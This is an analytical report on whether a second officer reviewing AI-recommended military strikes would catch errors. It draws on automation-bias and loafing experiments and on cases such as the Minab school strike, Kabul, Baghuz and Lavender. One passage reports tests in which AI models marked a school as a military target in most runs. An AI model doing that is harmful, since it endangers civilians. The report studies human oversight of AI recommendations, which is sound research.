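Later experiments looked directly at effort. Social loafing, or making less effort when others are doing the same task, appears even in simple activities such as clapping and pulling on a rope. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when a capable partner makes one's own work seem unnecessary.

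Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people three tasks in a simulated chemical plant. One was to check an automated system's diagnoses against two readings, which participants had to open themselves. Half believed they alone were responsible for these checks. The others believed that they and a partner were checking the same diagnoses without seeing each other's work, and knew that only the team's result would count.

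Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses. Two people who each checked 112 would have covered about 137 if each had chosen independently which diagnoses to check.

The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing had cancelled out the benefit of a second person. With only 36 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. The automation also never failed, so the study measured effort rather than errors caught.

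Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, added automation failures for people to find. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined result was no better than one person's.

A pair can still find more failures than one person even if each member finds 25 per cent fewer than they would alone. If someone alone finds a share s of the failures, each member of a pair finds 0.75s. If their misses are independent, the pair finds 1 − (1 − 0.75s)², which is greater than s whenever s is below about 89 per cent. For example, someone who would find 70 per cent alone would find 52.5 per cent as part of a pair, but the pair together would find 77 per cent. The lack of any gain therefore suggests that people working alone found nearly everything, that partners tended to miss the same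 failures, or that the experiment was too small to detect the gain.

The same reasoning limits how many approvers are worth adding. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recount a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan that assumes each new person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. On that assumption, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams do worse. This is a reason for caution about adding a fourth or fifth approver, but the limit hasn't been measured.

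### Checking after someone else

A second authority usually reviews a strike after the commander has approved it, rather than monitoring the system at the same time. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this arrangement in two experiments with 60 and 57 people. Participants searched blurred images that imitated mammograms for the letter E, using the mouse to sharpen a small area at a time. Some images contained a letter F as a distraction. The 320 images included 36 targets, nine in each quarter of the session, and a coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long.

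Some people worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team, but their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. In one experiment, second inspectors saw no earlier findings. In the other, they saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. These marks showed every target for the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

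| Average result | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found out of 9, second inspector blind | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Targets found out of 9, second inspector used to seeing marks (last quarter) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Seconds per image, second inspector sees marks | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| False alarms in the whole session, second inspector sees marks | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

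Inspectors working blind showed no sign of loafing. Pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, while people working alone found 40 per cent. The second inspector found about 42 per cent of the targets that the first had missed. By the earlier joint-miss formula, the correlation between their misses was only about 0.07. Two people who look separately at the same picture can therefore complement each other well if the picture shows what they need to find.

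The results for inspectors who saw marks were less clear. They spent less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. When the marks stopped, they found about as many targets as people working alone did. Pairs did about equally well in both experiments, and Cymek saw no obvious advantage for either method.

This weakens one argument for blind review, that it keeps the second officer from slacking. It doesn't test the other argument, that seeing a wrong answer can mislead someone, because none of the marks was false. The second inspectors had to find what their partner had overlooked, but never had to reject a confidently stated mistake, such as a block of flats labelled as offices.

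A busy reviewer may be more tempted to rely on a partner. Cymek describes earlier experiments in which people checked chemical products while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less, but those who could not see the ratings did not. This would be a reason not to give the second officer in a headquarters other duties during a review.

The blind pairs also raised few false alarms. Over the whole session they found about 11 more targets than a person working alone and raised 1.4 more false alarms. In the earlier example with invented rates, a second officer blocked about four additional sound strikes for each additional wrong one. Cymek's pairs did far better, but an officer looking at a warehouse from above may never be as sure as an inspector who sees a letter clearly and has to tell an E from an F.

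Real double checks have had mixed results. In breast screening, two radiologists often read the same mammograms. According to Cymek, some studies found that this detected slightly more cancers than a single reading, others found no difference, and one reported that the extra false alarms outweighed the gain. A comparison of blind and non-blind second readings found that blind readers detected marginally more cancers but raised slightly more false alarms.

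### People who check a machine's work

When software recommends a target, even the first officer is checking work the software has already done. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied a similar situation with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half the students worked alone. The others saw red marks that they believed came from a robot arm, which had simulated photographing the boards while they watched.

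The robot's marks were right for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter it missed five defects. Students who had worked with the robot found 3.3 of these on average, while those working alone found 4.2. The evidence is modest because there were so few students, and the reported test seems to be one-sided. In a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, the result would probably have fallen just short of the usual standard for significance.

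Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered around 90 per cent of it. They also said they had worked equally hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group were "looking but not seeing", meaning that they kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed.

If that explanation is right, records of a second officer's work may be less useful than they appear. A log could record that the officer opened the latest image and zoomed in on every building, but not whether the officer thought about what the buildings were. The written building descriptions in a blind re-estimate would be better evidence of that than clicks or viewing time.

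Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean following a machine's advice without analysing it (*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*). A second officer has two reasons to check less carefully, because the software and the commander have both already assessed the target. None of these experiments measured the effects of both reasons together.

### Deference to rank

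A second officer may also notice a problem and say nothing. Cymek reviews interview studies on medication double checks in which health workers described a tendency to defer to authority, skipped checks under time pressure and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. Interviews can show that these problems occur but not how often.

Deference can affect a review in two ways. A captain who sees that a colonel has approved a strike may stop looking for errors, assuming the colonel knows something that isn't in the file. Or the captain may find the clinic but decide that contradicting the colonel is too risky. In the second case, the captain would catch the error in a private test but still let the strike go ahead.

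Suppose a second officer recognises 60 per cent of the errors that a more senior commander missed, but raises only three quarters of those. The effective catch rate is then 45 per cent, and better imagery would not make the officer speak up more often. Blind review can keep the officer from assuming that the commander knows more, but speaking up depends more on incentives, such as what happened to the last officer who refused a strike.

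The inspectors in Cymek's experiment were strangers with equally little experience who sat behind partitions, so the results provide almost no evidence about the effects of rank. A command that plants errors to measure how many are caught should therefore pair officers of the ranks that would normally work together and count only the errors that the second officer formally stops.

### What improved detection

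Some of the best evidence supports giving people individual feedback. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found that people who shared a task checked the automation less and were more likely to miss surprising failures, but those who expected individual feedback checked significantly more than those who didn't. In the later *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared a task but expected feedback on their own performance found about as many failures as people working alone, and pairs then did better than individuals.

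Telling people they are accountable may help less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. For a second-authority rule, scoring each officer on planted errors therefore looks more promising than having the officer accept responsibility on a form.

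People may also take more care when they know a colleague will see their work. In Cymek's 2024 study, first inspectors who expected to pass on their marks spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 seconds for people working alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A commander who knows that a second officer will read the reasons for a strike might likewise check more carefully. The review can still be blind if the second officer reads those reasons last.

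In the 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. People don't learn from a general warning where to look for information missing from the screen. A short list of specific questions, such as when someone last confirmed the locations of nearby clinics, might work better, though the researchers didn't test this.

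Seeing failures seems to keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The same seems to be true with human partners. In an experiment that Cymek describes, people checking a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another, inspectors looking for flaws in metal were told that their partner was highly experienced. They did as well as inspectors who had not been told this, apparently because they could see that the partner had found only 66 per cent of the flaws.

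People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, so planted errors might improve a reviewer's attention as well as measure it. Airports already use fake threats for this purpose. A command would still have to watch for officers wrongly blocking more strikes, since expecting planted errors may make them suspicious of sound recommendations.

There is limited evidence that answering before seeing the machine's advice helps, because everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first and no group saw the advice first. Some cadets still changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Recording a first judgment lets others see it but doesn't prevent the officer from changing it. The procedure could require a written reason for any change, so that a commander or investigator could at least see when the machine's advice had changed an officer's mind.

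### How far the results apply to strikes

None of these experiments had a second officer review AI-recommended strikes. Kahn and colleagues describe their study, which tested cadets working alone, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest team experiments as future research.

Errors are probably much rarer in real use than in the experiments. The aircraft advice was wrong about half the time, and one in ten of Cymek's images contained a target. In breast screening, about 3 to 5 women in every 1,000 have cancer. An officer who reviews 40 recommendations a day would see an average of two wrong ones a day if the error rate were 5 per cent, but one every five days if it were 0.5 per cent. Long runs of correct recommendations would probably make officers less watchful, so they may catch a smaller share of errors than the experiments suggest.

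The experiments also gave participants feedback that a second officer may never get. Participants in the aircraft experiments learned the right answer after every practice round, and students who inspected circuit boards could study examples of each defect beforehand. Without such answers, a second officer can't learn in the same way which warning signs matter.

These experiments could overstate or understate how well a second officer would catch errors. They gave people seconds for each decision, while a second officer might have fifteen minutes. But the officer faces a harder question and may be ten hours into a shift, whereas Cymek's sessions lasted about an hour. Officers also know that lives depend on their decisions, which could make them more careful than students earning €20 or course credit.

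The largest difference is in the evidence available. Careful participants could have found every target in Cymek's images and every defect on the circuit boards. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder aircraft rounds from their measure of automation bias because a hidden feature made the advice impossible to check. The experiments therefore show how often people catch errors they can see, but not how often they would catch errors that can't be seen in a shared file.

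Suppose the commander has approved 30 wrong strikes, and 20 of the errors are invisible in the shared file, as in the earlier example. If the second officer catches 42 per cent of the other ten, as Cymek's blind inspectors did with missed targets, he or she catches only 14 per cent of all the errors. With the same invented costs and a 10 per cent chance that delay loses the target, review would be worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds 9.4 per cent. If all the errors were visible, the threshold would be 3.3 per cent.

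A better experiment would use pairs of serving officers and archived targets. Some second officers would receive only the commander's file, and others would also get a newer image or a separate list of civilian sites. Distinguishing a catch rate of 40 per cent from one of 60 per cent with reasonable confidence would require each group to face about 97 planted errors that the commander had missed. If these made up one file in twenty, each group would review about 1,940 files, which would take 485 hours at fifteen minutes per file. Planting errors more often would greatly reduce the hours needed, but it would probably make the officers look more vigilant than they would be on an ordinary shift.

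## What investigated strikes show about checks before an attack

Investigations of mistaken strikes show what information officers had when they approved them. None of the known inquiries tested a second-authority rule, so any conclusion about whether one would have helped is an inference. For most of the strikes, there is also no public evidence that AI recommended the target. But a second officer reviewing AI recommendations would face the same kinds of error, such as an outdated record or a misread video.

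### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

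Other counts differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April, including 120 students and 26 teachers. Figures from March were higher. *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (The Week) gave at least 175, and *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (Fox News) reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180, which nobody had independently confirmed. In July, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (Associated Press, 2026) found that there was still no final accounting.

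US records classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which it had once been. The grounds belonged to a neighbouring naval base until 2015. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. The school had a website and appeared on online maps. Officials told Bloomberg that a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

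Several people probably had a chance to catch the error. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound was probably on a list of planned targets that US Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Staff would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But reviewers who had outdated information and didn't compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

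No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were optional but had become routine. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and officials told Bloomberg that the command had also decided not to involve the team in planning. They couldn't say whether the team's usual checks would have raised doubts about the site.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed officials, and there is no published investigation to test them against. In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that by mid-October the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said the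 investigation was still under way. The report does not seem to have been released since. Under the House defence bill, the House armed services committee would receive the report within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start until the investigation was officially finished.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a duty under Article 57. Its report isn't binding, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

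### How far AI was involved in Minab

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had gathered the intelligence and analysed the satellite images. The sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, because it can process far more information. Six months later, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven system, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why the staff expected this.

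Both accounts may be right. People could have left a bad record in the database, and others could then have assumed that the software would catch it. That would be an error of omission, because staff would have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

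People involved in the investigation also told Bloomberg that the school went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. If so, software helped nominate or rank it. That doesn't show that the software made an error, because a program can work as designed and still process a false record.

AI with newer images might not have recognised the school. Vals AI, a research organisation, gave current AI models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed children on a playground, and asked them to mark or rank military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of ordinary runs, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report. Results varied considerably between developers. The request may have encouraged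 the models to find targets, and asking neutrally about each building's function might have produced fewer mistakes. Still, a command would need to test such a model on cases like Minab before using it as a second check.

### Whether a second officer would have found the school

The Minab strike resembles the earlier example of a school recorded as a barracks. The strike's collateral damage estimate isn't public, but a threshold based on it might well have required only one approver. Triggers based on old imagery or an unconfirmed site function would have been more likely to require a second.

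A second officer who looked at a public map, or could search the system that held the 2019 note, would probably have found the school, while one who only reread the same file would have seen the site described as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Minab is therefore strong evidence for giving a reviewer separate information, but weak evidence for requiring a second signature.

A second officer could have reviewed a fixed target like this one during planning, without delaying the war. If each file took 15 minutes, ten officers working eight hours a day could review 1,000 targets, roughly the first day's total, in just over three days, provided planners finished the list in time.

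PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites a CNN report that senior US commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster, so its account should be treated with caution. If CNN's reporting is right, the command already had the information needed for a simple rule that sends a target to a second authority whenever an officer overrides a warning about it.

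Reports also conflict on whether there was time to reconsider during the attack. Fox News described two strikes about 40 minutes apart. In Stewart and Ali's Reuters report *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, a munitions specialist judged that the strikes on the school and base were simultaneous or nearly so. If there was a gap, a second officer watching live video might have seen children after the first explosion, but no public evidence shows that anyone was watching.

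### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The damaging information in Minab was old, but in Kabul US forces had hours of live video and misread it. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces had intelligence about a possible further attack involving a white Toyota Corolla.

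US forces followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching the drone video took his stops for visits to militants and the water containers he loaded for explosives. They believed an attack on the airport was imminent, and the commander fired when the car reached the courtyard of Ahmadi's home.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented his review in November 2021. He found no violation of the law of war and attributed the strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. He also found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, although he stressed that a viewer could easily miss the child in real time.

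Adding another viewer to that room would probably have made little difference. A second officer who arrived in the seventh hour would have heard about the Corolla and the supposed explosives before looking at the screen, and would have interpreted the containers accordingly. Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias in strike cells, the teams that run such attacks. One option is to assign someone to challenge the shared interpretation.

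The strike cell could have sent the recording to a blind reviewer, an analyst who knew nothing about the warning, and asked what the driver was doing. The reviewer might have done better, plausibly answering that he was collecting colleagues and filling water containers. Checking his stops against a list of aid organisations might also have identified one of them as his employer's office.

Eight hours was long enough for this kind of review, but the rule might not have required it. US officials described the strike as self-defence against an imminent threat, which a broad exemption would cover. If the exemption covered only attacks expected before a reviewer could answer, a second officer could have started the review while the car was still driving around the city.

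The review would also have needed a way to receive outside information quickly. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned, only seconds before the missile hit, that civilians were probably present, possibly including children. A second authority in contact with the CIA's analysts might not have received that warning any earlier. The analysts might have raised a weaker suspicion sooner if they had known hours before that someone could stop the strike, though nothing public confirms that they had such a suspicion.

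The published findings don't attribute the mistake to AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Biden administration responded by building up civilian-protection teams, but that the Pentagon had largely dismantled them by the time of the Minab strike.

### Baghuz, 2019

On 18 March 2019, US aircraft bombed an encampment at Baghuz in eastern Syria, the last territory the Islamic State group held there. Syrian partner forces were under attack and had asked for air support. The US ground commander believed no civilians were in the target area.

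General Michael Garrett later reviewed the case for the Army, and the Pentagon released a summary in May 2022. He found that the strikes killed 52 fighters and four civilians and wounded another 15 civilians. He concluded that the commander had received repeated assurances that no civilians were present, and had not broken the law of war. He criticised how the command reported and investigated the strike.

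Earlier reporting gave a much larger possible toll, with The New York Times writing in November 2021 that about 80 people had died. Central Command told the newspaper that it could not classify about 60 of them as civilians or fighters, partly because some women and children had carried weapons during the fighting. The official review settled their status for the Pentagon, but the difference between the two tolls shows how much the finding depends on who counts as a fighter.

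Repeated assurances that no civilians are present add little to the first unless they come from independent sources. Suppose civilians are as likely to be present as absent, and an observer always reports "none" when there are none but overlooks them one time in five when they are there. After three independent assurances, the chance that civilians are present is 0.2³ ÷ (1 + 0.2³), or 0.8 per cent. If all three people are repeating one observer's judgment, the chance is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 17 per cent. A commander who hears three confident assurances over the radio may not know whether they are independent.

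According to The New York Times, staff at the US air operations centre in Qatar were watching high-definition drone video and saw women and children before the bombs fell, while the unit that called in the strike was using lower-quality video and didn't know about the other drone. An officer in Qatar with the power to stop the strike could therefore have been a useful second authority, because that officer would have had better video than the commander.

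Such a rule would probably have exempted the strike, since the commander was defending troops under fire. A command could still give the air operations centre an emergency veto. The strike would go ahead without waiting for the centre's consent, but anyone there who saw civilians could call it off. This would give less protection than requiring a second authority's consent, but it would add almost no delay.

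### Lavender in Gaza

The accounts of Lavender describe a review practice used for thousands of decisions rather than a single strike. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said the army allowed its wide use after checking several hundred cases by hand and finding it about 90 per cent accurate at identifying people connected to militant groups.

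The sources said that officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had chosen someone. In the reported 20 seconds, an officer mainly checked that the target was male, because the groups' fighters were men, so a female target was an obvious mistake. That check could not catch the errors the sources described, such as selecting a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

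The Israeli military says Lavender is a database and denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It says analysts must independently verify each target against the law and its own rules. No public inquiry has settled the dispute, so the 20-second reviews and the 10 per cent error rate remain claims by Abraham's sources.

The sample's error rate is also hard to apply to later use. The sources said that the army sometimes used a broader definition of a militant, and that the system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A sample checked under a strict definition gives little information about the people added under a broader one.

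If the figures are right and the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A second officer who repeated the 20-second check that the target was male would have caught almost none of the errors the first officer missed. Reviewing each person for 15 minutes would have taken 9,250 hours, or about 48 days with eight reviewers working around the clock. These totals cover everyone marked, whether or not they were attacked, and many strikes may never have gone beyond the planning stage.

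Under the reported casualty limits, a threshold based on the collateral damage estimate could have left many of the strikes with one approver. A rule covering every target nominated by software would have triggered a review by a second officer, but that officer could have caught the mistaken identities only if they had the raw intelligence and enough time to read it.

### A vehicle in Barisha

The public record links AI detection more directly to a US attack in Syria in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that the software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

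A man named Barakat told NPR that he was travelling home from an olive press in the vehicle. He lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, the software may still have worked correctly, because there was a vehicle and the people watching had missed it. The error would have been to treat a vehicle moving near a raid as hostile. A second officer could have asked what evidence there was about the people inside, but the raid was under way about 300 metres away, and a commander protecting those troops would probably have used a self-defence exemption.

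### A strike that officials stopped

One well-documented refusal to strike predates military AI. On 20 December 1998, US intelligence indicated that Osama bin Laden would spend the night in part of the governor's residence in Kandahar, Afghanistan. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, senior officials held an urgent teleconference about whether to attack with cruise missiles.

General Anthony Zinni, who headed Central Command, predicted that well over 200 bystanders would be killed or wounded and worried about a nearby mosque. The senior intelligence officer on the Joint Staff apparently estimated half as many casualties and no damage to the mosque. Officials also doubted the source, and by one account several hours had passed since the last sighting. They decided not to recommend the strike to the President.

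The Joint Staff's deputy director for operations told the commission that later intelligence suggested bin Laden had left before the missiles would have arrived. If so, the strike could have killed many people without hitting him. The deputy director still thought the strike should have gone ahead, and bin Laden went on to organise the attacks of 11 September 2001.

This was a collective decision by senior officials rather than a second officer's veto. It was closer to a useful second check than the Kabul case was, because the group compared two casualty estimates and questioned the age and source of the intelligence. The officials couldn't tell from the disagreement which estimate was right, but they learned that neither was reliable.

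There is much less detail about a more recent example. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Bloomberg didn't report whether any of these would have led to a mistaken strike, or whether an officer cancelled a strike because of them.

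### Which cases become public

When someone stops a strike, there is no damage to examine and there are no bereaved relatives seeking an explanation. The records usually stay secret, and nobody may ever learn whether the target was really a school. The 1998 decision became public because a commission with access to secret records investigated the September 11 attacks.

The refusals that become public also tend to be those that someone regrets. Officers and officials had a reason to talk about the missed chances to kill bin Laden and Mullah Omar, but few would write about a commander who chose another target after a deputy found a clinic near a warehouse. The public record may therefore make refusals look more harmful than they usually are.

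Looking only at strikes that were carried out can also make checks seem less effective than they are. Suppose one headquarters receives 100 wrong recommendations and stops 90 of them, while another receives ten and stops none. Outside investigators would see ten mistaken strikes from each. Cases like Minab and Kabul can show how a check failed, but not what share of wrong recommendations checks stop.

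Even the record of completed strikes is uneven. The monitoring group Airwars reports that the US-led coalition twice rejected the 18 March incident, evidently the one at Baghuz, as not credible, and reopened its assessment only after widespread media attention. For the wider battle of Deir Ezzor, the province that includes Baghuz, the United States had conceded fewer than 30 civilian deaths against Airwars' minimum estimate of 695, whereas for Mosul it had conceded more than a third of the alleged casualties.

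Leaks also affect which cases become known. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the media obtained, before it was available online, a report in which the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians. An inquiry is more likely when a strike kills many people, leaves identifiable weapon fragments or happens where reporters can work. A mistaken strike on two people in a car may not be investigated, so the known cases probably overrepresent large disasters relative to ordinary errors.

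### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

One way to avoid this bias is to compare all the recorded strikes in a campaign instead of choosing famous ones. Shabibi did this for Somalia, where Manson reports that Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. The results appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes the version The Intercept published.

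| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The rise in deaths came mainly from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

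The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be chance. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), an increase of roughly 6 percentage points. With so few strikes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 17. This calculation assumes that the strikes were independent and that reporting was equally complete in both periods, which may not be true.

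Airwars has to work from incomplete evidence. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) explains that its Somalia records combine local and US media, military statements, other monitors' work, information requests and social media. Of the 329 likely US airstrikes the study selected, US Africa Command had claimed 245, and the other 84 are attributed to the US on other evidence.

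Estimates of civilian harm differ even more. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths over the whole campaign, while US forces have confirmed five. Airwars may include some fighters whom local sources described as civilians, and the military may classify some civilians as fighters. Because these problems affect both periods, they distort the comparison between them only if they changed over time. For example, more attention from journalists after 2017 could have raised the recorded toll.

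In March 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement for near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians, as The Intercept (2020) reported. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the change also allowed Africa Command to attack anyone it considered a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, and reduced the requirements for vetting by other agencies. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes.

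Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The loss of outside vetting is especially relevant to a second-authority rule because, at about the time the software arrived, it removed people who might have objected. The Somalia figures are at least as consistent with harm from fewer checks as with harm from AI, and they aren't enough to separate the two.

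The before-and-after comparison also mixes two sets of rules, because only about the last nine months of the earlier period came after the March 2017 change. Comparing those months with the period after Maven's arrival would partly control for the new policy, but there would be few strikes to compare, and commanders may have taken time to use their new powers.

Early Maven may have made mistakes. Manson reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10 per cent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. But those figures are not specific to Somalia, and the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. A program that missed most vehicles could also have led to fewer strikes, depending on how officers used it.

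Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair challenge to claims that it did, but it doesn't show that Maven made either worse, because harm might have risen even further without the software.

To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, in the same period and under the same rules. To assess a second authority, they would also need to know who reviewed each strike and which recommendations the reviewers refused. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used.
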